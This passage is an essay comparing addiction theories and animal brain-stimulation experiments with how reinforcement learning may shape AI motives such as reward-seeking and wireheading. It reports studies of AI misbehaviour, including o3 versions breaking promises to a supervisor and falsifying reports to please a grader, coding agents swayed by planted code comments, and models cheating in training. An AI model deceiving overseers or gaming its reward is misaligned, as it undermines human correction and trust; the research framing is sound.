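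He borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, who wants to eat cream cake, but would rather be slim because he is vain, and also wishes he were less vain. A rule against cake is easy to follow because Elster can tell whether he has eaten any, but it is much harder for him to tell whether he has been vain. He can therefore use a clear rule to resist cake for the sake of his vanity, but has no such rule to help him become less vain. Similarly, "eat what you need" might serve a person better than a strict diet, but only if they could tell when they had broken it.

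Ainslie supports this with experiments in which people repeatedly chose between two sums of money. When taking the larger sum reduced the sums on offer later, most people soon learned to take the smaller one. When the game had a fixed length and taking the larger sum instead lengthened the wait before the next choice, people tended to keep taking it and earned less overall. Most changed their strategy once the experimenter pointed out the delays. The experiments show that people neglect losses they are not counting. Ainslie relies mainly on clinical examples for the claim that rules become rigid, which the experiments did not test.

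If he is right, the interest that controls an impulse can capture the mind, just as the impulse can. A person may stop overeating after many years by adopting a diet, then follow the diet at the expense of their health, friendships and work.

### The rational addict

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, reject the whole picture of competing interests. They assume that a person has stable preferences and a consistent plan for maximising satisfaction over a lifetime. Past use of an addictive good builds up a stock, which fades at a steady rate:

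change in stock = present use − fading rate × stock

A good is addictive for someone if using more of it now leads them to use more later. When this effect is strong, there is a threshold of accumulated past use. A person above it uses more and more, perhaps up to some high but steady level, while a person below it gradually stops. A temporary shock can push someone over the threshold permanently. Becker and Murphy give the example of soldiers who began using heroin under the stress of the Vietnam War, although most of them stopped after they came home.

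Becker and Murphy's model also accounts for people who quit abruptly, because the more present use depends on future use, the less sense it makes to cut down slowly. They accept that many addicts are unhappy, but argue that these people would be unhappier without the drug. They compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say the same about marrying, and argue that both will act once they find a way to make the long-term benefits outweigh the short-term losses.

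Some evidence favours this view. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person had fallen by 34% eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, which suggests that many smokers cared about distant harms. Their theory also predicts that people will smoke less as soon as they learn that cigarettes will cost more in future. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* found that earlier evidence for this prediction was fragile, but confirmed the prediction using tax rises that US states had passed but not yet put into effect. Redish took the theory to predict only ordinary sensitivity to price, but Becker and Murphy expect demand for addictive goods to be more sensitive to price in the long run than demand for other goods.

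But a hyperbolic discounter who foresees a tax rise may also cut down, so looking ahead does not show that a person's preferences are consistent. Ainslie's reply concentrates on behaviour that the two theories explain differently. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a drug that makes them ill if they drink. A person with stable preferences would have no reason to restrict their own future choices, and would never dread doing something they knew they would regret. Becker and Murphy can explain why an addict would look for a less painful way to quit, but not as easily why one would arrange to be punished for drinking. They have similar difficulty explaining why the woman begged for limits on her access to her brain stimulator.

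### Whether discounting causes addiction

Even if preferences reverse, discounting may not cause addiction. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* reports that people with substance use disorders discount the future much more steeply than others. Steep discounting might lead to drug use, drug use might make discounting steeper, or something else might cause both.

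*Trajectories of delay discounting and smoking from adolescence to young adulthood* (Dali, Poulton and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,668 people in four European countries from age 14 to 22. At each stage, participants answered 27 questions about whether they would prefer some money now or more later. Those who discounted later money more steeply were more likely to start smoking occasionally, and smoking did not make their discounting any steeper, which suggests that the discounting came first. The effect was small, and a discount rate about 2.7 times as high went with a 7% higher rate of starting.

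Dali and colleagues found no significant effect on the move from occasional to daily smoking, which is closer to capture than starting is. But they estimated a 9% increase for that step, with a range from a 1% decrease to a 21% increase, so the study can't rule out an effect as large as the one on starting. A weak link would do little to weaken Ainslie's account, because he thinks that everyone overvalues immediate rewards and that addicts differ in losing their resistance.

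*Episodic future thinking modulates delay discounting in individuals with problematic substance use* (Chen, Wang and Fan, 2026) reviews attempts to change discounting directly. It reports that vividly imagining future events reduces both discounting and drug use in people with substance use disorders. This makes it more plausible that discounting helps cause drug use, though the exercise might reduce drug use in other ways.

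Studies of this kind mostly measure how steeply people discount, whereas Ainslie's argument depends on the shape of the curve. A steep exponential discounter might also choose the drug, but would never change their mind merely because the drug was near. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* leaves open whether hyperbolic discounting explains unhealthy acts that go against a person's own goals. Newall and Peacey (2026), in *It will be worth it, in the end*, doubt that short-sighted choices come from an irrational way of weighing the future. They instead model people as reasoning within limits about complicated sets of choices.

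Redish does not regard discounting as the root of addiction either, but as only one of ten possible failures in his broader framework. *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process*, his group's reply to commentators, adds others that arise from learned reactions to cues. If separate systems for planning and habit control behaviour, they can conflict even when no reward is delayed. Ainslie draws on Redish's framework when he lists the causes of temptation, so the two agree about much of the biology. They disagree about whether the conflict comes from a fault in the decision-making machinery or from the normal way people value the future.

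### When a preference is only temporary

Ainslie has since made his account less dependent on discounting. Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, comments on a paper about proxy goals, which are measurable stand-ins for what a person or organisation wants. He argues that the brain selects addictive and ordinary goals by the same reward process, and that the two differ in how long the preference for them lasts. Hyperbolic discounting could make a preference temporary, but so could an unexpected burst of appetite. Such a burst resembles the temporary rise in "wanting" that Zhang and colleagues describe.

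This answers those who doubt that discounting is the cause, but it also limits what Ainslie can call an addiction. By his test, a drug preference that never wavered would be an ordinary goal, however much harm it did. Likewise, an AI system in which one value had taken over completely and no longer met resistance would be captured but not addicted.

Ainslie's kind of bargaining requires a mind that has preferences that shift with time, faces similar choices repeatedly, and foresees how its present choice affects later ones. It must also remember its past choices well enough to lose confidence in itself. Standard reinforcement learning discounts future rewards exponentially, so it gives a system no reason to change its preference just because a reward is near. The account would apply better to an AI agent that worked on a long project, kept a record of its decisions, and repeatedly found shortcuts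 more attractive when they were close than they had been during planning.

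## Whether existing values would block a new reward

The bargaining Ainslie describes begins once a person is already tempted. Many people are never tempted by cocaine, even though they know it produces intense pleasure. Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI built like a brain might behave, is sure that cocaine would give him very strong feelings, yet he is almost indifferent to taking it. If people aimed at reward itself, this knowledge ought to tempt them more than it does.

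Writers on AI disagree about whether a trained system with many values would be similarly unmoved by a very strong reward. Some expect its existing values to keep it from pursuing the reward, while others expect training to favour whichever value makes it pursue reward most directly.

### How reinforcement builds shards

The more hopeful view comes mainly from shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022. A shard is an influence on decisions that past reinforcement built and that certain situations activate. In their main example, a baby's brain has an inborn circuit that produces a reward when the baby is hungry and tastes sugar. The baby happens to grab a pouch of juice and takes a sip, and the reward strengthens whatever led to the sip, such as a tendency to reach for a pouch in the middle of the baby's view. Later, the baby learns to keep track of things that are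 out of sight. If the baby then turns round, sees a pouch and drinks, the reward also strengthens the tendency to turn round when there is juice behind. These tendencies gradually join into a juice shard that can influence plans with several steps.

Other shards grow in the same way around toys, parents and friends. When the child considers a plan, each active shard "bids" for or against it, meaning that it pushes the decision towards the things that past rewards reinforced. The thoughts that led to the sugar reward were about juice, so the juice shard bids for plans that lead to juice. It would bid against a plan to stimulate the sugar circuit with a wire, because the child would probably drink less juice afterwards.

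Which shards are active depends on the situation. Pope and Turner use this to explain why someone might avoid the sweets aisle in a supermarket. A shard that can plan ahead steers the person away because seeing the sweets would activate the craving.

The theory is much less exact than Redish's model or Ainslie's. Lawrence Chan, who wrote a sympathetic critique of it, points out that it has no precise definition of a shard, no procedure for finding one in a neural network, and no rule for combining bids. The theory also has trouble explaining the salt experiments, because the cue attracted the rats before any reward could have built a shard for salt.

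### Why reward need not be the goal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) applies this reasoning to AI. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at the time, so the reward strengthens the computations that get rubbish into bins. If the robot later learns that the button causes reinforcement, its training has still given it no reason to press the button. It even has a reason not to, because pressing would reinforce more pressing, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

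Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably find the behaviour that earns the most reward, but only if they consider every possible action. Turner remarks that such an algorithm could force a person to become a drug addict, even if the drugs were on the other side of the world. Real learners don't explore this thoroughly, and an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

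Turner limits the argument to training methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without building a model of the world. He also accepts that some people care about reward for its own sake. He expects intelligent agents to value reward to some extent, though not as their main goal.

Even these training methods can produce an agent that follows reward when its source changes. Suppose developers train a network with a memory to choose between two levers. Only one lever gives reward, and from time to time the rewarded lever changes. The network does best if it learns to switch after a few failures. It can then keep finding the rewarded lever after training ends and its weights are fixed.

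Turner describes another way an agent could come to value reward. If a diner thinks "this pizza is going to be so rewarding" and then enjoys the pizza, the reward strengthens that thought along with the thoughts about pizza. What an agent comes to value therefore depends on what it was thinking about when the reward arrived. The robot was dealing with rubbish, but a language model has read a great deal about tests and scoring before its reinforcement learning begins, so it may well be reasoning about its score. Turner wrote that he had not yet analysed the effect of this earlier training.

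### One dose of ketamine

Peli Grietzer's example shows how an existing value might stop a new one after a single lapse. A man studies mathematics every evening and cares a lot about doing it well. Someone gives him ketamine, and he takes it before starting work. He enjoys himself but makes no progress. The reward reinforces taking ketamine before study, but he also learns that ketamine ruins his work, so his mathematics shard now weighs against taking it again. That shard outweighs the one for ketamine, which is still weak after a single dose.

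Shard theory doesn't specify how bids combine, but suppose they add up. Suppose also that each dose raises the bid for ketamine by 0.5, and that the mathematics shard bids 3 against anything certain to ruin an evening's work. If the man is convinced after one dose that ketamine ruined his evening's work, the total is 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, and he doesn't take it again.

Suppose that he partly blames tiredness, and each bad evening makes him only 10 percentage points more confident that ketamine is the cause. The mathematics shard's bid against the drug then grows by 0.3 per dose while the bid for the drug grows by 0.5, so he keeps taking it. After ten doses he is certain that it ruins his work, but by then the bid for the drug is 5 and the opposing bid has reached its maximum of 3. If each evening had raised his confidence by 20 points, the opposing bid would have been 0.6 after the first dose,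 and he would have stopped. In this example, the outcome depends as much on how quickly he learns about the harm as on how much he cares about mathematics.

Grietzer suggested testing the idea in a video game. Researchers would train an agent to jump high, then let it find power-ups that raise or lower how high it can jump. They would then add green potions, which lower the agent's jumps but multiply its reward enough to increase the total. Grietzer tentatively predicted that the agent would try the potions, learn that they weaken its jumping, and then avoid them. He later said he had not run the experiment, and nobody appears to have published a result since.

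The result would probably depend on the kind of agent. One that cannot predict the consequences of its actions has no way to represent the damage to its jumping, so extra reward would make it drink more. A useful experiment would compare such an agent with one that learns a predictive model. It would support Grietzer's explanation if only the agent with the model gave up the potions, and count against it if both agents kept drinking. Researchers would also need to check whether the avoidance lasted, because agents in training often try actions at random, and every accidental sip would reinforce drinking.

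### Evidence that older values persist

In the closest published experiment, Brown and Young (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. They rewarded each agent for reaching one kind of object, such as a red cross, then trained copies of these agents to reach a different kind. This gave them 108 agents, which they tested in mazes containing two objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs held out for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often.

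After the second stage, an agent still placed some value on the features it had learned to value in the first, even those irrelevant to the new goal. When the old and new goals shared a feature, the agent also came to value the new goal's other feature much less than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent that already valued crosses would place less value on the colour of a new cross. Reversing the order of the two stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

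These results support the claim that early values persist and can hold back later ones, but they are closer to blocking than to the veto in Grietzer's example. The agent's interest in crosses already led it to the new reward, so it had little left to learn about colour. Grietzer's mathematics shard has to oppose the new reward, and Brown and Young did not test that kind of conflict.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that three language models, working as coding agents, readily broke instructions that went against strongly held values such as security and privacy, but resisted pressure to abandon those values. However, comments planted in the code could weaken even safety-related values. The pressure came only from text, so the study doesn't show what would happen if training had rewarded the models for giving in.

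Existing dispositions can also survive because a model never tries the alternative. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, suggests that many current models finish reinforcement learning without learning to cheat in ways that would have earned more reward, because they never came across those ways of cheating during training. This protects the model much as never trying cocaine protects Byrnes, but discovering one such cheat could end the protection.

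### How a new value could still win

An agent can veto a reward only if it connects that reward with the harm it causes. If ketamine left the man's evenings free but slowly damaged his memory, his mathematics shard might not oppose the drug until it already strongly influenced his choices. The agent that Ognibene and colleagues simulated failed for a similar reason. Delaying the green potion's effect on jumping would show how long the delay can be before the veto fails.

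The older value must also exist by the time the reward arrives. When asked what would happen if an AI pressed its reward button early in training, Turner replied that developers should keep the button away from it until it can foresee the effects, just as parents should keep cocaine away from a baby. He thereby concedes that his argument depends on which comes first, the value or the reward. Brown and Young's results make it more plausible that the order matters. Researchers could test this by giving some agents the potions before they had learned to jump.

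One shard might also starve the others of reinforcement. Shard theory predicts that shards that plan ahead will gain power over shards that only react, because they can steer the agent away from situations that would activate their rivals. Chan is unsure whether shards would compete like this or merge, but he illustrates the idea with an agent that follows each shard with a probability that depends on its score. If two shards have equal scores, the agent follows each half the time. If reinforcement then raises one score by 3, the softmax formula gives that shard a probability of e³/(e³ + 1), or about 95%. The agent now follows the other shard only about 5% of the time, even though that shard's score hasn't changed.

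This can help or harm the person. Concern for health may keep someone away from the sweet shop until the craving fades, but desire for a drug may also keep someone away from the family and friends who would have strengthened their other interests.

A veto also has no effect when the agent cannot choose what reinforces it. The card player's medicine changed how rewarding gambling was without giving him a plan to reject. Similarly, developers choose the tasks and scoring in AI training. A model might influence its training by refusing to try certain actions, but it normally cannot choose which of its actions are rewarded.

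### What changes after the first experience

Byrnes explains his indifference to cocaine by how brains learn what to want. Roughly, the brain credits a reward to whatever thought is active when the reward arrives. Reading about cocaine doesn't produce the drug's reward, so the thought of taking it gets little credit. When he considers trying it, he judges the plan by the values he has now, not those he would have afterwards.

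He distinguishes a weak desire to wirehead, which is wanting more reward if other things are equal, from a strong one, which is being willing to do anything to get it. He thinks almost everyone has the weak desire, which he roughly equates with wanting to feel good, and almost nobody has the strong one. An AI that understood its own reward would probably also develop the weak desire, because the idea of reward would get some credit whenever reward arrived. In his view, it would not develop the strong desire as long as anything else had also gotten credit, although he allows that an AI with the weak desire might modify itself to have the strong one.

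In a forum discussion called *AGI and Wireheading*, Byrnes describes how trying wireheading once could change whether a person's existing values block it. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions, only record which patterns of thought came before a reward, without any understanding of the world. Before someone has wireheaded, the basal ganglia have not linked the thought "I am going to wirehead" to any reward. Afterwards they link it to an enormous one and keep bringing the thought to mind. Byrnes suggests that a committed wirehead might be as horrified at giving up the wire in their brain for a family as a parent would be at neglecting their family for the wire.

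Grietzer and Byrnes therefore disagree about how dangerous the first dose is. Grietzer assumes that reinforcement is gradual, whereas Byrnes considers a reward so large that one experience is enough. In the earlier example, a first dose that added 5 to the drug's bid would make the drug outbid the mathematics shard immediately, however quickly the man learned about the harm. Researchers could look for the reward size at which one dose is enough by giving trained agents a single potion and varying its reward.

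Byrnes expects developers to find out quickly that a "baby" AI with easy access to its own reward channel will wirehead and do nothing else. He doesn't know whether an "adult" AI with established values would do the same. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he describes a slower danger, which is that continued learning tends to fit an AI's motives more and more closely to its reward function, including the function's mistakes. For instance, if approval from people counts as reward, the AI may come to want to force people to approve. An AI whose desires don't quite match its reward is safer in this respect, but training can't teach it anything without bringing the two closer together.

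### Reward as evidence about value

A mind might have a more principled reason to refuse an artificial reward. *Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) starts from a puzzle about what reward is. Reward has to be simple enough for the brain to produce automatically when someone eats or gets hurt, but it is also supposed to be what the person ultimately pursues. If it were both, the best life would consist of pressing a button that produced reward, yet people regard that kind of life as a sickness.

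His solution is to separate the two roles. A reward signal is evidence about what he calls basic value, just as light reaching the eye is evidence about an object's distance. The mind tries to estimate basic value and act on the estimate. An artificial reward is like an optical illusion, and people can discount it once they know where it comes from. Other information can also change the estimate. For example, someone may want a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

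De Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational agent of this kind would not wirehead, since doing so would only give it misleading evidence. That follows almost directly from how he defines such an agent, but whether any real learner can discount a reward because it knows the source is an empirical question. Addiction suggests that people often can't. In Redish's model, for example, the dopamine surge raises the drug's value whatever the user believes about the drug.

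He acknowledges a related failure, in which learning does not settle on the right values because the signal is consistently misleading. For example, the real aim may be healthy eating while the signal responds to sugar. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an AI no protection against this, because the algorithm is designed to maximise whatever reward it receives. Researchers could test the proposal in an AI by telling an agent that certain rewards were faulty and checking whether those rewards still changed its later behaviour.

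### The argument from selection

Chan's main objection to Turner is that, in the long run, training is likely to favour motives that aim at reward itself. Reinforcement learning keeps whatever earns more reward, and developers now train models on very many kinds of task. Caring about passing software tests would help a model with programming, but not with writing an essay for a grader or solving a mathematics problem. Trying to score well helps with all three. As tasks multiply, fewer substitutes for reward match it on all of them.

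Turner had already answered a simpler version of this argument by pointing out that evolution selected for people who passed on their genes, yet didn't produce people who care above all about doing so. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it, such as reaching the goal. Chan's argument is harder to dismiss because it explains why things that always accompany reward should become rarer. Turner allowed that a wide range of tasks might all reinforce thinking about reward, while each more specific motive gained strength only on its own tasks.

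Mallen and Shlegeris take a position between the two. They identify three kinds of motivation that could each earn the maximum reward in training. The first is a desire for reward or something closely tied to it. The second is a desire for something else, with the model scoring well to gain influence. The third is a patchwork of narrower motives that together cover every task, which is what shards would most naturally form.

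The patchwork of narrow motives has none suited to a new kind of task. If the model can still work out what would score well, training will strengthen the more general motive that led it to do so. But if developers use only a few kinds of scoring, a handful of narrow motives would be enough. Narrow motives are also quicker to act on, because the model doesn't have to work out what its grader will reward.

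*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that reward is only one of several simple targets that training could favour. A model might instead want each of its actions to be reinforced, or want developers to choose it for use even if that meant getting less reward. Redwood calls these motives "fitness-seeking". They apply to every task, and a model can act on them without first working out how scoring well serves a more distant goal.

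Redwood Research's later essay, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), gives particular attention to models that have some fitness-seeking motives but are otherwise harmless. These are the composite minds that the addiction comparison describes. But the essay does not predict that fitness-seeking will necessarily take over. It describes these motives as unstable, because one copy of a model might adopt a more ambitious goal while working and pass it to other copies through shared memory. Many fitness-seekers would also take little to satisfy, unlike an addict whose drug use keeps growing.

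None of this rules out the veto in Grietzer's example. Mallen acknowledges in *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* that the model leaves out how reflection and deliberation affect an AI's motives. A veto depends on such reflection. An AI that could foresee where its training was leading might avoid the actions that would strengthen reward-seeking, and selection can't reinforce actions the AI never takes.

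The most direct evidence on selection comes from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents describing a conflict between what its automatic grader rewarded and what OpenAI's leaders wanted. They then gave the copies a task that required breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

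| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A test of whether it would falsify reports gave a similar result. Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly sided with the grader on harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use, though the trend was weak or mixed on some. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the models' choices changed much less over the run, so the later versions had probably not just become more responsive to the documents.

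The late version's behaviour on the promise task comes close to capture, since one consideration largely determined whether the model kept its word. But Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, so the result doesn't show which of Mallen and Shlegeris's motives the training produced. The result also shows the effect of more training, whereas Chan's argument is about more kinds of task. Researchers could test that argument by keeping the amount of training fixed and varying how many ways they score the model. They could also test whether older values would slow the trend by repeating the o3 run with a model that already valued honesty strongly.

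## Experiments on animals

Nobody can ethically give a person an overpowering new drive to see which of their other interests persist. Researchers have done roughly this to rats and mice since the 1950s, first with electrodes and later with drugs and lasers. Some animals give up everything else for one reward, as popular accounts describe, but whether they do depends heavily on which part of the brain the researchers stimulate and what else the animal can choose.

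### Brain stimulation and food

James Olds discovered the effect while giving a rat short pulses of current through an electrode in its brain. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to the spot where it had last received a pulse. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954), Olds and Milner reported that rats would press a lever repeatedly for no reward except the current, if the electrode was in the right place.

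*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that when a pedal did nothing, rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour and at most five times an hour after that. When it delivered a rewarding current, they stepped on it at least 200 times an hour, and up to 7,000 times with the electrode in the most effective place. One rat with an electrode in its hypothalamus, a region that helps control hunger and other drives, stimulated itself more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate. But a rat with an electrode in the septal area, further forward, was soon sated. It responded 1,000 times an hour when it had access to the pedal for one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had access for all 24 hours.

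Olds also made rats cross an electrified grid to get more stimulation, and raised the shock until they stopped. Well-fed rats put up with far more pain for brain stimulation than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours put up with for food. This shows how strong the drive was, but none of these rats had to choose between stimulation and food.

Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, gave hungry rats a choice between food and brain stimulation. The rats could earn food for only one hour a day, and during that hour a second lever delivered the stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus neglected food to the point of starvation, while rats with septal electrodes kept eating. The familiar story of the rat that starves for pleasure comes from this experiment, but the one-hour limit matters a great deal. A rat that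 can eat at any time will survive if its hunger sometimes outweighs its desire for stimulation, but for these rats that had to happen during one particular hour. When Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous Opportunity for Reinforcing Brain Stimulation*, gave rats both food and stimulation around the clock, the rats kept eating.

The current may have activated an existing drive rather than created a new one. At some sites, rats stimulated themselves more when they were hungry. One rat responded three times as often to a weak current on days when it had not eaten. At other sites, the rate depended on the level of male sex hormones. Olds concluded that the brain has separate reward systems for food, sex and other needs, and that an electrode can activate one of them. If so, the electrode in the starving rats may have activated part of the system that normally rewards eating, without supplying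 any food. The rats would then not have acquired a value from outside that competed with hunger.

### Stimulating only dopamine neurons

An electrode excites every cell near its tip, so Olds could not tell which cells mattered. Researchers can now use a virus to make only the dopamine neurons sensitive to light, and then activate them with a laser through a thin fibre. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (2013), Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues did this in a region that helps start movements. Their mice learned to press a lever to turn on the laser, and pressed as much in a second hour-long session as in the first, whereas animals that work for food slow down as they get full.

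The mice still adjusted their pressing to its results. They stopped almost at once when the lever no longer worked, and pressed less when pressing delayed the next stimulation. They also soon slowed down when each stimulation required five more presses than the last. When the laser stayed on for as long as they held the lever down, they held it for shorter and shorter periods, which suggests that the stimulation was not simply a pleasure they wanted to prolong. Behavior can therefore come from a drive that is impossible to satisfy and still change quickly in response to its consequences. But Rossi and colleagues tested only four to eight mice in each condition, and pressing never hurt them.

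### Taking a reward under shock

In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction* (2015), Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues in Christian Lüscher's laboratory in Geneva let mice stimulate their own dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, the midbrain region whose dopamine neurons are most closely linked to reward. After 12 days of training and three further sessions without punishment, every third stimulation came with a half-second shock to the feet, and a new cue warned the mice before each shock. Other mice went through the same procedure with cocaine or sugar solution.

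| Reward | Mice | Kept going (fell by less than 20%) | Stopped (fell by more than 80%) | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine stimulation | 34 | 23 (68%) | 10 | 1 |
| Cocaine | 22 | 5 (23%) | 16 | 1 |
| Sugar solution | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |

The sugar result shows less than it appears to, because Pascoli and colleagues set the shock at a level that would stop mice pressing for sugar, and these mice had unlimited ordinary food. Olds's hungry rats did cross an electrified grid for food. The table shows that some mice will accept a shock for cocaine or dopamine stimulation that well-fed mice won't accept for sugar.

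The gap between stimulation and cocaine is more informative, because the shock was the same and both rewards raise dopamine. Pascoli and colleagues suggest that stimulating dopamine neurons directly may be more addictive than any drug, since drugs have other effects. Cocaine, for example, also raises serotonin, and the laboratory's later work indicates that serotonin opposes one of the brain changes behind perseverance. The share of animals that persevere with direct stimulation also varies, and Lüscher, Robbins and Everitt (2020), in *The transition to compulsion in addiction*, put it at about half.

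The cocaine figure has held up better. *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* (Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues, 2022) reports that 8 of 35 mice, again 23%, kept taking cocaine despite shocks.

### How one action wins

The animals in these experiments have to weigh a reward against a shock, and two brain regions are especially important for this. The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, tracks what outcomes are worth and helps compare them. It sends signals to the dorsal striatum, deeper in the brain, which helps turn these comparisons into actions.

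The Geneva group found that connections from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal striatum were stronger in mice that persevered. Nature News' *Brain circuits of compulsive drug addiction identified* (2018) presents this as a possible reason only some drug users become compulsive.

A stronger connection could be enough to make the mouse press the lever despite the threat of a shock. Suppose the cortex sends a signal of 1 in favour of pressing, the connection passes it on at full strength, and the threat counts for 1.2 against. The total is −0.2, so the mouse stops. If the connection becomes 50% stronger, the same signal counts for 1.5 and the total is +0.3, so the mouse presses, even if it expects no more from the stimulation and no less pain from the shock. The stronger connection resembles the gain in Zhang and colleagues' model of incentive salience, except that the change in the connection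 lasts.

The stronger connection in persevering mice might be a result of their behaviour and not its cause, because these mice also received more stimulation and more shocks. To test the effect of the shocks, the researchers gave other mice the same number regardless of what they did, and found no change in the connection. According to Swissinfo, a persevering mouse stopped pressing when the researchers directly reduced activity in the circuit, and a mouse that had been in control became compulsive when they increased it. These changes in behaviour are much better evidence of a cause than the difference between the two groups alone.

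Suppressing the orbitofrontal cortex itself had a similar effect in the 2015 study. Only 5 of 16 mice persevered while a drug suppressed activity there, compared with 14 of the same 16 when they later faced the shocks without the drug. Every mouse had the drug first, so some of the increase might have come from practice. But the proportion that persevered on the drug was well below that in the original group, where 23 of 34 mice persevered without ever having had the drug.

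The 2022 study looked at when the connections change. The dorsal striatum has two main kinds of output cell, one with D1 dopamine receptors and the other with D2. After training with cocaine but no shocks, all the mice had stronger connections to D1 cells and none had stronger connections to D2 cells. After four sessions with shocks, the persevering mice had stronger connections to both, while the others no longer had stronger connections to D1 cells. The researchers needed brain slices to measure this, so they pieced the sequence together from different groups of mice instead of following the same mice throughout.

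In the usual account, D1 cells promote actions and D2 cells suppress them, so it is odd that the connections to D2 cells are also stronger in mice that can't hold back. The D2 cells might be suppressing competing actions, in which case the mouse would be both pushed towards the lever and less likely to do anything else. The experiment did not test this.

If this sequence is right, cocaine alone makes a mouse ready to persevere despite punishment, and experiencing the punishment completes the change. Something similar could happen in an AI system trained by reinforcement if the penalty for cheating were too small, with each penalised attempt making cheating more likely.

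### When the threat counts for less

In the sum above, the mouse would also press if the connection stayed the same and the threat of a shock fell from 1.2 to 0.8. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found evidence of something like this in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*. The superior colliculus is a part of the midbrain that helps animals turn towards important sights and sounds and escape from threats. Its cells responded less during punishment in mice that kept stimulating their dopamine neurons under shock than in mice that stopped.

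Yang and colleagues then changed the activity of these cells with a drug that acted only on cells they had modified. When they inhibited the superior colliculus, the number of mice that persevered rose from 6 to 16 out of 20. When they activated it in another group, the number fell from 12 to 7 out of 24. Neither change affected how much the mice stimulated themselves without shocks.

Taken alone, the drop from 12 to 7 could easily be chance, although the mice that had persevered did take significantly fewer stimulations. Animals sorted by one test also tend to score closer to the average on the next, but that would have made the mice that had stopped press more in both groups. They pressed more only when Yang and colleagues inhibited the superior colliculus. The results therefore support a real effect, more strongly for inhibition than for activation.

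A mouse can apparently keep pressing through shocks either because its motive to press is stronger or because its motive to stop is weaker. An observer who saw only the behavior could not tell which had happened. The same problem would arise with an AI system that ignored a penalty, since its attraction to the reward might have grown or its other values might have weakened.

### How few rats meet three criteria

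Resistance to shock is only one feature of addiction. In *Evidence for Addiction-like Behavior in the Rat*, Deroche-Gamonet, Belin and Piazza (2004) let 58 rats take cocaine for about three months, then measured whether they kept taking it when it came with a shock, whether they kept trying for it when a signal showed it was unavailable, and how hard they would work for a dose. On each measure, a rat met the criterion for addiction-like behavior if it scored in roughly the top third of the group. Ten rats, or 17%, met all three criteria.

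Because of that cut-off, no more than a third of the rats could have qualified, however severe or mild their behaviour was, so the 17% does not measure how common addiction is in rats. The three behaviours tended to occur in the same rats, which is the more interesting result. If the behaviours had been unrelated, only about one rat in 27, or two of the 58, would have met all three criteria by chance.

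When researchers punish rats for seeking cocaine rather than for taking it, a similar share, about 20%, keep seeking it. Lüscher and colleagues describe a procedure in which pressing one lever sometimes gives the rat access to a second lever that delivers the drug, and sometimes gives it a shock instead. This procedure is closer to human addiction, in which people may take great risks to obtain a drug long before they feel its effects.

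### When the animal has an alternative

In most of these experiments, an animal that gives up the drug gets nothing in its place. Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, let rats choose either a dose of cocaine or a drink sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Most of the rats (94%) preferred saccharin. The preference persisted with larger doses of cocaine and in rats whose cocaine use had already escalated.

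Social contact competes with drugs even more strongly. Venniro, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Volitional Social Interaction Prevents Drug Addiction in Rat Models*, trained rats to take methamphetamine or heroin and then let them choose between the drug and time with another rat. They almost always chose the other rat, whatever the dose and however long they had gone without the drug. Even rats that had scored high on tests of addiction like those of Deroche-Gamonet and colleagues did so. The rats chose the drug more often when the researchers delayed the social reward or punished them for choosing it, but a rat's addiction score did not predict how much its choices changed.

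Animals do choose drugs over other rewards under some conditions. Aigner and Balster (1978), in *Choice Behavior in Rhesus Monkeys*, offered monkeys a choice between cocaine and food every 15 minutes for eight days. The monkeys chose cocaine almost exclusively and lost weight. Cocaine suppresses appetite, so each dose may have made the monkeys less likely to choose food next. However, Lenoir and colleagues' rats still preferred saccharin when already intoxicated.

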